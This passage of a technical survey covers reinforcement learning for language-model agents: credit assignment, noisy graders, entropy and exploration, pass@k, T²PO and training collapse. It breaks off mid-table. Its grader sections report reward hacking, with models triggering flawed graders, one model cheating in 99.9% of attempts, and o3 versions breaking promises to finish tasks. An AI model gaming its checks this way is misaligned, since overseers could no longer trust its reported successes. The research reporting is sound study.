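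On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents, GiGPO beat GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter model (38.2% against 33.3%) but not with an 8-billion-parameter one (26.1% against 27.7%). The smaller GiGPO agent took 6.7 turns on average, against 10.8 for the smaller GRPO agent, and never opened a document that contained the answer. The discount may be partly responsible, because it gives higher returns to actions near the end of a successful attempt and so favours short attempts.

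Yin and colleagues let the model help assign credit. When its history gets too long, the model writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that mattered. The training code then looks for similar cited turns in other attempts at the same question. If a turn is cited in at least two attempts, the code increases its advantage when all of those attempts succeeded and increases its penalty when all of them failed.

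This method, Self-Credit, scored 47.0% with the larger model and 40.6% with the smaller one. Part of the improvement over GRPO comes from the summaries, since a method with summaries but no turn-level credit scored 36.9% and 32.1%. The remaining 8 to 10 points are still a large gain, although the test has only 83 questions. Without the extra penalty for repeated failures, the scores fell to 34.9% and 26.5%, and the smaller model searched excessively without settling on an answer.

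#### Value functions for whole turns

A critic can score each turn without needing matching states. In standard PPO, the critic estimates a value at every token. Li and colleagues argue that this makes values harder to estimate in agent tasks, because the text usually grows by one token at a time but sometimes by a whole web page. Their method, Turn-PPO, treats each complete output as one action and estimates values only between turns.

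This also makes discounting practical. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, a reward after 50 turns keeps about 61% of its weight at the first turn. With 0.99 per token, a reward after 5,000 tokens would keep about $10^{-22}$ of its weight, so the early tokens would get almost no signal.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO per token | PPO per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
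| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Measured by average reward, scoring whole turns helped clearly in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, but hardly at all in the shop. The results also depended heavily on the settings. Training could stall or diverge unless the critic learned five to ten times as fast as the policy. Feng and colleagues found that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 54.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO.

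A critic doesn't solve the problem of tasks that never succeed, either. If it predicts a 30% chance of success and the attempt fails, the model can learn from that single attempt. But once the critic correctly predicts that the agent will always fail, the advantages are zero again.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic information that the agent doesn't have. The agent writes a program for a simulated user and can ask questions for up to ten rounds. It earns a reward only if the final program passes ten hidden tests. The critic has access to the reference solution during training, so it can estimate how likely a question is to reveal a missing requirement.

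A standard critic adds a new output layer to a language model and trains it to predict a number. Zhou and colleagues found that this generalised poorly, which they attribute to how different the task is from predicting text. Their critic instead bases each turn's score on the probability that a language model gives to the agent's output. They train it on pairs of recorded attempts so that the better attempt gets the higher score overall. The resulting agent beat those from other methods by 6 percentage points. The method needs a reference solution for every training task, which may not exist for tasks such as using a shopping site or answering a research question.

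#### Rewards for progress

Another option is to reward the agent each time it gets closer to its goal. *PROGRM* (2025) describes a model that estimates how much of a task is complete, from 0 to 1. The reward for a step is the increase in this estimate.

To get training data, the method compares pairs of successful attempts at the same task and extracts their longest common subsequence, the longest list of actions that appears in both in the same order. For the shirt, this might be five steps: search, open the right product, choose red, choose M and buy. An attempt that completes the first three steps and then picks size L gets a progress label of 0.6. Its first three steps each earn 0.2, even though the purchase fails.

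The experiments used 150 test tasks in an Android app for how-to articles. An agent trained on a model's judgment of the final outcome succeeded at 58.7% of them. The success rate was 59.3% (one more task) with progress rewards based on automatically extracted recipes, and 62.0% (five more tasks than with outcome judgments alone) with progress rewards based on the app's own milestones. These differences are too small to show that progress rewards help.

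Recipes also require some successful attempts, so the method can't label a task that the agent has never completed. And if the agent completes a task in a new way, the recipe may not register the agent's progress.

#### Discarding uninformative groups

*Dynamic sampling* replaces groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, but it does not change credit assignment. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, popularised the technique for maths.

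The discarded attempts still cost money. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems and counted the attempts needed to match GRPO's best accuracy. GRPO needed 16.0 million, DAPO 42.0 million and their method 10.6 million. Their method made 32 attempts at each problem and added another 96 only if between 12.5% and 75% of the first 32 had succeeded. With groups of 16 attempts, which are closer to what agent training budgets allow, GRPO needed 1.0 to 1.4 times as many attempts as their method.

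On agent tasks, filtering can also remove useful data. When Wang and colleagues added dynamic sampling, a filtering method, to GRPO, success fell from 62.4% to 49.6% on ALFWorld and from 57.7% to 46.2% on WebShop. They attribute the drop to how the agent learned to format its output. The agent had to put its reasoning and its action between specific tags, and the training code subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward if it didn't.

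Because malformed output was penalized, a group of failures could still provide a training signal. Suppose eight attempts fail and two of them also have malformed output, with a penalty of 0.1. The mean reward is −0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the six well-formed attempts get an advantage of +0.58 and the two malformed ones get −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation gives this small penalty as much weight as success and failure have in other groups. Early in training, every attempt failed in many groups, so the model quickly learned the correct format from them. The filter removed these groups because it was based only on whether attempts succeeded. In the runs with filtering, the share of correctly formatted outputs was less stable.

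The explanation doesn't cover all the results. When Wang and colleagues combined filtering with GiGPO, the format remained stable and success on WebShop rose from 56.6% to 76.8%, but success on ALFWorld still fell from 81.1% to 60.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, filtering also hurt performance on ALFWorld, though it slightly improved GRPO on WebShop. Their best method included filtering and reached 92.7% on ALFWorld, so filtering isn't always harmful there. A safer filter would at least compare the full rewards, including penalties, and discard a group only when they are all equal.

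### Chance in the environment

A reward can be misleading even if the grader is perfect. Suppose an agent has mastered the shopping task, but a page fails to load in one of eight attempts. That attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so the strongest signal in the group penalizes the agent for a failure it didn't cause. If page failures ruin one attempt in ten, 57% of the groups at this task will contain both successes and failures. Without page failures, every attempt would succeed and these groups would have no effect on the model.

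Random environment failures affect good and bad decisions equally, so their effects cancel out over many updates. They still add noise, especially when batches are small. But the agent learns to avoid actions that lead to failures, such as opening a page that often times out.

A live website also changes. If the red shirt sells out while a group is running, the later attempts fail at a task the earlier ones could complete, and GRPO compares them as if the conditions were equal. If the shirt sold out before the group started, all attempts fail and the model learns nothing. A redesigned page can also break GiGPO's state matching or the recipes behind progress rewards.

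### Mistaken graders

When successes are rare, even a fairly accurate grader can record more false successes than true ones. Suppose it misjudges 2.8% of failures as successes and 2.8% of successes as failures. The table shows what it would record for 10,000 attempts.

| True success rate | Real successes recorded | Failures recorded as successes | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
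| 1% | 97 | 277 | 74% |
| 10% | 972 | 252 | 21% |
| 50% | 4,860 | 140 | 2.8% |

At a true success rate of 1%, these errors also make more groups look useful. About 26% of groups of eight would appear mixed, and dynamic sampling would keep all of them, although only 7.7% of groups really are mixed.

Random errors nevertheless leave the average direction of a policy-gradient update unchanged. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of failures that the grader accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of successes that it rejects. If the true reward is $r^*$, the average recorded reward is

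$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Subtracting the group average removes $\rho^+$, so the errors only multiply the average signal by $J$, which is 0.944 in the example. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that $J$ determines whether training works. If $J$ is positive, errors mainly slow learning. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse.

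Noisy rewards slow learning much more when successes are rare, because false successes make the rewards more variable. Before any division by the standard deviation, the learner needs roughly four times as many attempts to get an equally precise update at a true success rate of 1%, compared with about 12% more at 50%. Filtered behaviour cloning does not subtract the average reward, and at a 1% success rate, 74% of the attempts it imitates would be failures.

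Real graders often make far more mistakes. In *PROGRM*, the model that judged final outcomes accepted more than half of the failed attempts. The progress models were much more accurate:

| Grader | Failures accepted, as a share of all attempts | Accepted attempts that really succeeded | Success rate of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 22.0% | 71% | 58.7% |
| Progress model, extracted recipes | 7.3% | 89% | 59.3% |
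| Progress model, app milestones | 1.3% | 98% | 62.0% |

The true success rates in this comparison match those of the trained agents, so each grader apparently scored attempts by the agent it had helped train. Some of the outcome model's errors may therefore be ones that its agent had learned to cause. Either way, a much more accurate grader led to only a slightly better agent.

### Experiments with noisy graders

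Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of automatic graders in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly argue that the kind of errors a grader makes matters more than how often it makes them. Programs that compare answers with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, while language-model judges and weak software tests err mostly by accepting wrong answers. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests.

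Models can tolerate many random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of maths questions, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. False successes also did more harm than false failures. In coding experiments with $J = 0.3$, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false successes and 16.0 when most were false failures, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards.

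*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that such experiments show robustness. Random errors cancel out, but real checkers usually follow fixed rules and so repeat the same mistakes. The paper also finds that some earlier datasets of supposedly wrong answers included correct ones. On data without this flaw, neither dynamic sampling nor a more elaborate form of clipping did better than plain GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, replacing 10% of the answer key with a model's own wrong answers lowered scores by 1.5 points, and replacing all of it lowered them by 9.8.

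The worst reward errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. When including the word earned a reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to do it.

Sparse rewards make a flawed grader more dangerous because a trick has a positive advantage whenever the grader accepts it more often than the model's average attempt. A trick that works half the time has an advantage of −0.3 when honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, but +0.49 when they succeed 1% of the time. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that models able to alter their grader cheat most readily when legitimate rewards are scarce. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts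 and solving only 1.2% of the problems.

Agents often have the means to cheat because they can edit files and run commands on the machine where the tests are. Making the graders harder to manipulate can help. In one set of tool-use tasks, this reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate, though the models tested had already finished training.

Most of this evidence comes from maths and code, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used models from the Qwen family. Those models can improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may have seen the test before, because when given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how grader errors affect agents during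 training, so the comparison in *PROGRM* is some of the closest evidence, though it wasn't designed to study this.

### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn a general habit of doing whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a coding task. Copies of an early version broke the promise 40% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing and 24% if they had learned the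 reverse. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

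## Exploration and exploitation in language-model agents

Even a perfect grader can only score what the agent tries. Suppose the shopping agent nearly always searches for "red shirt" and buys the right product in 30% of attempts. A longer query that includes "cotton" might work 60% of the time, but the agent has hardly ever used it. The agent can *exploit* what it has learned by repeating the first query, or *explore* by trying the second more often, even though the second may be worse.

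Most language-model agents explore only by random sampling. The system draws each token according to the model's probabilities, so the agent tries an action only as often as the current policy produces it. If the better query has a probability of 1%, a group of eight attempts includes it 7.7% of the time. If a solution takes three unusual choices in a row, each with a probability of 1%, the agent finds it about once in a million attempts. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that evens out the probabilities before sampling, makes rare queries more common, including useless ones. The starting model therefore strongly affects what reinforcement learning can discover.

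### How the policy narrows

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, analyse a simple policy that stores a separate score for every action and computes its probabilities from these scores. On average, a policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes an action's score by

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\, \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)$$

The advantage is multiplied by the action's probability because the agent tries common actions more often. This can hold back a rare action even if it is the best one. The table uses a step size of 1 and an agent that chooses between three queries and succeeds 38.6% of the time overall.

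| Query | Success rate | Advantage | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 50% | +0.114 | +0.068 | 60% | 63.3% |
| Poor | 20% | −0.186 | −0.073 | 39% | 35.7% |
| Rare | 80% | +0.414 | +0.004 | 1.00% | 0.99% |

The rare query has by far the largest advantage, yet its probability falls because the usual query's score rises 16 times as much. More attempts per update wouldn't help, since these changes are already averages. Once the poor query has disappeared, the rare query's probability starts to rise. But starting from 1%, it would need about 180 steps of this size to become as likely as the usual query, and a few unlucky failures could set it back.

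The policy's entropy falls in this example, from 0.72 to 0.70. For small steps, Cui and colleagues derive the change as

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \operatorname{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\ \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when likely actions also have high advantages, as they usually do for a model that already has some skill. Rewarding these actions makes them even more likely. Attempts at the same task then become more alike, so more groups of attempts end with equal rewards.

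Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and code. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. They fitted the two with a single curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems, $H$ is the average entropy per token, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and dataset. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, for example, accuracy would be 42% at an entropy of 0.6 and 49% at 0.1. Accuracy could not exceed $b - a$, or 50%, because entropy can't be negative. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

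The close fit doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a curve with two free constants may fit them well whatever the cause. Cui and colleagues caution that other models and off-policy data show different patterns. When they deliberately changed the entropy, they found no relationship between its level and accuracy.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training objectives on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The methods' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on and still reached 61% and 71% on a maths test. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between the methods mean little.

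They also found that failed attempts had higher entropy per token than successful ones, for every method and both model sizes. A fall in entropy can therefore mean that the model has stopped making certain mistakes. But all the trained models they could assess also used fewer distinct strategies in their correct solutions. An agent loses nothing when it stops opening random products, but if it forgets how to filter by size, it may fail in a shop where searching by size doesn't work. Average entropy can't be used to distinguish these cases. This may be why, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes, some studies find that preserving entropy helps and others find that reducing it does.

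### New solutions or better odds

If training mostly makes familiar actions more likely, it may not teach the model to solve anything new. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. They make $n$ attempts, count the successes $c$, and compute the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

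Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, while pass@$k$ at large $k$ measures the share of tasks the model can solve at all. Suppose a model solves one task 20% of the time and another 2%. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 40%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern on maths, code and problems with images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. In one maths run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. On university-level science problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*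 (2025) reports the same pattern for two smaller models.

With so many attempts, a model could guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the starting model's solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the coding results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

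Lower entropy only partly explained the trained model's lower pass@k. When the trained model's temperature was raised until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the starting model's. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 attempts also helped only a little. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every $k$.

These tasks all took a single answer. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested agents on 100 questions that needed two searches, where the second query depends on what the first one finds. With 64 attempts per question, the starting model solved 77 and the GRPO-trained model 81. With one attempt, the starting model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% against 33.5%, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found.

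This is weak evidence for new abilities, because after training the model solved five questions it had not solved before and failed one it had. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. A question that a model solves in 1% of attempts also has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" questions occasionally before training.

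*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It compares trained agents with their starting models on coding, tool use, database queries and a grid game, and the trained agents stayed ahead as $k$ increased. Their lead shrank when the number of turns was tightly limited, and on some tasks the starting models did better.

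Zhu and colleagues sampled 16 actions each from the starting model and the trained model in the same situations. The trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of game situations. Right after a deliberately inserted mistake, they were better in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of game situations. When the models continued from such a mistake in the game, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time and the starting model 38.6%. Training had mainly improved recovery from errors, which takes extra turns.

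The starting model also assigned the trained agent's individual actions almost the same probability as its own, but whole successful trajectories were far more probable under the trained model. Small changes in the probability of each action compound over a long task. If a task takes 20 correct decisions and training raises the chance of each from 70% to 90%, the success rate rises from 0.08% to 12% and pass@64 rises from 5% to nearly 100%, although the starting model could already make every one of those decisions. Making existing behaviour more reliable could therefore leave pass@k unchanged on short problems and raise it greatly on long ones.

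### Keeping the policy varied

The traditional remedy for falling entropy is an *entropy bonus*, which adds $\alpha H$ to the objective to reward uncertainty. Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. A KL penalty also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

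*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to the advantage instead. This strengthens the update for tokens at which the model was uncertain, often words such as "because" and "however" that connect steps of reasoning. The gradient calculation treats the term as a constant, so it doesn't directly reward the model for becoming more uncertain.

Another option is to loosen the upper clipping limit on the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. With the usual limit of 1.2, an action with a probability of 0.01 gets no further encouragement once it reaches 0.012, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. The limit therefore restricts rare actions most, and raising it to 1.28 gives them slightly more room. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this by proving that, with random rewards, upper clipping lowers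 entropy and lower clipping raises it.

Cui and colleagues also noticed that a few tokens account for most of the fall in entropy. At the first step of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and their KL-Cov method penalises changes to the tokens' probabilities. The table shows average scores on seven maths tests.

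| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with looser upper clipping | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Neither method guarantees stable training. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the accuracy of the larger model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, warns that Clip-Cov slows the loss of entropy but does not prevent every collapse. It also describes runs in which low entropy was productive, and recommends reading entropy together with validation scores.

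### Why randomness is costly over many turns

Most of these results come from maths, where a bad sample spoils one answer. When an agent takes a bad action, it affects the rest of the attempt. If each turn carries a 2% risk of a mistake the agent can't undo, such as buying the wrong shirt, the agent has a 55% chance of completing 30 turns without one. If extra randomness raises the risk to 5% per turn, that chance falls to 21%.

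Randomness also accumulates within a turn. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing a stray word or breaking a command, 18% of 200-token outputs contain at least one such error. The agent then sees an error message or irrelevant page it wouldn't normally encounter, which makes its next choices less reliable.

More randomness can produce more new actions but also make it harder to recognise the good ones. If the agent tries a better query on turn 2 but ruins the attempt with a random click on turn 9, GRPO penalises the query along with the click.

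Rewarding novelty directly doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhai and colleagues trained a second agent with a bonus of 0.1 whenever it retrieved a combination of documents that was new in the current batch. It correctly answered four two-search questions that the starting model had missed, but missed three that the starting model had answered correctly. This was no better than plain GRPO.

### Easier tasks, demonstrations and saved states

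Developers can also change the tasks or the starting point so that ordinary sampling finds successes more often. A *curriculum* orders tasks by difficulty. The system estimates the success rate on each task, trains the agent on those it sometimes solves, and moves to harder ones as the rates rise. A shopping agent might start with instructions that specify only a colour, then add size and price. If the agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts at each easy task, 98% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, so almost none are wasted. DigiRL, a method for training phone agents, uses a value function to choose which tasks to train on.

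A curriculum helps only if the skills carry over to later tasks. An agent that learns to buy the first red shirt it sees may have to unlearn this once size matters. The success rates also need regular updates, which require more attempts. *What Broke & Why* mentions a run with a curriculum based on the number of turns. The run did well early on, but its responses later became far too short. Zhu and colleagues' method, BudgetMix RL, instead mixes different turn limits throughout training. They report better results than standard training at both tight and generous limits.

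Demonstrations can make a useful action common enough for reinforcement learning to find it. They can come from the model itself rather than from a person or a stronger model. In *T²PO*, a method for multi-turn agents, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the starting model on the tasks, kept its high-scoring attempts and trained it to imitate them before reinforcement learning began. Without this stage, final success on WebShop was 61.3% instead of 81.6%. The model could already do everything in the data, but training on it made correctly formatted, sensible actions much more frequent. More than a few passes over the data weakened the model's reasoning, so the researchers allowed at most five.

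Training on outside demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would almost never sample, but it can also displace behaviour the model already has. Zhai and colleagues trained one model to imitate 200 expert search trajectories built from the questions' annotated evidence. Over 64 attempts at a question, it used an average of 14.7 different query sequences, compared with 40.1 for the starting model and 45.5 for the GRPO model. It gained three of the two-search questions and lost seven. The demonstrations that helped in Yue and colleagues' experiments were long reasoning traces from a stronger model, so the variety and content of demonstrations probably matter more than whether developers use them.

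A third approach is to branch from intermediate states. If only one attempt in ten reaches the right product page, eight full attempts give the agent less than one chance, on average, to practise choosing a size there. The system can instead save the shop's state when an attempt reaches the page and start eight continuations from it. All eight face the same choice, which makes their outcomes easier to compare. Branching also takes fewer turns. If the page comes after five of ten turns, the branches take 45 turns in total, including the five shared turns, while eight full attempts take 80.

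Branching requires an environment that can restore a saved state. A simulated shop can restore a saved basket, but a live website usually can't. Branching also trains the agent on states it may seldom reach by itself, so the agent still needs practice with complete tasks.

### Controlling uncertainty with T²PO

Wang and colleagues developed T²PO (Token- and Turn-level Policy Optimization) after examining attempts from training runs that had become unstable. They attribute the instability to *hesitation*, in which the agent keeps reasoning within a turn after it has stopped learning anything new, or repeats similar actions across turns without making progress. Both behaviors add random tokens to the attempt without testing a different approach.

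T²PO measures the agent's uncertainty at each token as

$$M_t = \alpha \tilde H_t + (1-\alpha)(1-\tilde C_t)$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The confidence, $C_t$, is the average of $-\log p$ over the few most likely tokens. It is high when one token dominates, because the others in the set then have tiny probabilities. The tilde means that each quantity is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of entropy and confidence.

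The first rule ends unproductive reasoning. Once the output has reached a minimum length, the system averages the change in $M_t$ from one token to the next over a window of about 20 tokens. If the average drops below 0.0001, the system inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model must then write its action. This might happen when the shopping agent has settled on the third shirt and is restating its reasons. A fixed limit of 450 tokens applies regardless of the average.

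The second rule compares whole turns by the geometric mean of $M_t$ over each. If a turn's mean differs from the previous turn's by less than 0.001, the system discards the new output and samples another from the same state, up to a maximum number of tries. This small form of branching lets the agent try a different action without restarting the task.

However, similar uncertainty doesn't always mean similar content. Two useful searches for different products could have nearly the same average uncertainty, and the rule would then reject the second. Discarding outputs also changes the distribution of the training data in a way that the importance ratio doesn't correct.

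T²PO calculates advantages the same way GiGPO does, so comparing them isolates the effect of the two rules fairly well. All methods in the table started from the same imitation-trained models. The figures are success rates over three random seeds, and those for WebShop include the variation between seeds.

| Method | WebShop, 4B | WebShop, 8B | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.6 ± 4.1 | 69.5 ± 8.0 | 77.4 | 80.7 |
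| GiGPO | 73.8 ± 3.0 | 77.9 ± 4.9 | 80.5 | 85.2 |
| GiGPO with dynamic sampling | 74.0 ± 8.2 | 78.4 ± 5.1 | 80.9 | 89.1 |
| T²PO | 81.6 ± 0.4 | 82.4 ± 0.6 | 90.2 | 92.4 |

T²PO beat the best alternative by 3.3 to 9.4 percentage points, and the gain was larger for the smaller model. On WebShop, its results also varied much less between seeds, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation. The agent needed about 25% fewer turns during training. On seven sets of search questions, T²PO beat GiGPO by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

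It's less clear that the two rules work for the reasons Wang and colleagues give. On WebShop with the smaller model, neither rule alone beat plain GiGPO, which uses neither and had a success rate of 73.8%. The turn rule alone reached 73.3%, and the token rule alone reached only 63.7%. The rules may depend on each other, or these runs may have been unusually noisy. A fixed limit on reasoning length, with no measurement of uncertainty, reached 79.2%, about two thirds of the way from GiGPO to T²PO.

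## How training collapses

A training run can look healthy for a hundred updates or more and then lose most of what the agent has learned. ARLArena, a study by Wang and colleagues, compared training methods on four agent tasks. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, two of the methods improved faster than GRPO at first, then collapsed around step 130. The table compares the metrics monitored in those runs with those from a stable run.

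| Monitor | Stable run | Collapsing run |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Rises gradually | Rises quickly, then falls steeply |
| Size of the gradient | Steady | Explodes |
| KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch | Steady | Explodes |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Grows slowly | Grows quickly from the start, then explodes |
| Share of outputs in a valid format | Rises gradually | Rises quickly, then drops sharply |

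Malformed outputs can make a collapse self-reinforcing. A malformed command usually gets an error message, so more attempts fail and the next training batch contains more failures.

The early stages of a collapse can be hidden in averages. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes small test runs in which average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence stayed steady while the most extreme importance ratios kept growing. The growth appeared first in text that the agent wrote after a tool call. A tool can return text that is very unlikely under the reference model, and small policy changes then produce large ratios. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

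### Importance ratios over long attempts

PPO and GRPO correct for outdated data one token at a time. The exact correction for a whole attempt is the product of the ratios of all its tokens:

$$\omega = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t$$

If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely than the old policy did, the attempt gets a weight of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If it makes each token 1% less likely, the weight is 0.00004. A few attempts can therefore dominate the batch.

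The *effective sample size* measures this problem. As a share of the batch, it is $1/\mathbb{E}[\omega^2]$, which equals 1 when all weights are equal. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so most ratios lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The average squared weight is then $e^{0.0025\,T}$.

| Tokens in the attempt | Average squared weight | Effective share of the batch |
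|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 148 | 0.7% |
| 20,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | practically zero |

With the exact correction, a batch of 128 attempts of 2,000 tokens each is about as informative as a single attempt. At 20,000 tokens, a length ALFWorld attempts can reach, the correction is useless.

GRPO avoids the product by giving each token only its own ratio. This keeps the variance manageable, but it corrects only for the choice of token in a given situation, not for how often the current policy would reach that situation. Suppose the shopping agent used to search for "red shirt" and now searches for "red cotton shirt". On the results page for "red shirt", it may still choose as before, in which case the ratios there are close to 1 and the update gives that page full weight, even though the agent now rarely sees it.

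Clipping doesn't fix this. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a product of clipped ratios differs from the true product. In the example with 1,000 ratios of 1.01, none reaches the usual limit of 1.2, so clipping changes nothing, even though the exact weight is 21,000. Methods for long attempts have to accept either biased or extremely noisy updates, and in practice they accept the bias.

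### Penalties without a floor

Negative advantages are riskier than positive ones because they can push an action's log-probability, $\log \pi(a)$, down without limit. For a policy that computes its probabilities from a score for each action, the gradient of $\log \pi(a)$ with respect to the action's own score is $1-\pi(a)$. Updates that reward an action therefore shrink as its probability approaches 1, while updates that penalise it grow as its probability approaches 0.

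Fresh data limits this effect, because an agent that has almost stopped opening the wrong shirt rarely produces another attempt to penalise. But an old batch contains the mistake as often as the old policy made it, so the learner can keep penalising an action that the current policy now rarely takes. The probability removed from that action goes to other actions, including ones the agent has never tried, which may be how malformed outputs become common.

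The importance ratio weakens the penalty as the action becomes less likely, and GRPO's clipping removes the penalty once the ratio falls below 0.8. CISPO and SAPO, the two methods that collapsed in ARLArena, still apply a penalty below that point. CISPO limits the ratio itself, while SAPO replaces the hard limit with a smooth curve. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the penalty, assuming a lower limit of 0.8 for CISPO and a temperature of 1 for SAPO's curve.

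| Ratio of the failed action | No clipping | GRPO | SAPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

GRPO's clipping does not cap the ratio for a failed action that has become more likely since the rollout, so a ratio of 10 makes the penalty ten times as large. Many training systems add a second cap for this case.

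### Clipping rules compared

Wang and colleagues began with a setup meant to keep any method stable. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate its own successful attempts, penalised malformed output and added a KL penalty. On ALFWorld, the format penalty raised GRPO's success rate by 7.3 percentage points, and the KL penalty added another 18.1. The researchers then tuned each method until its success rate levelled off.

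The first three columns of the table show success rates. The last shows the share of problems from AIME, a US school maths competition, that the model solved at least once in four attempts with a code interpreter.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
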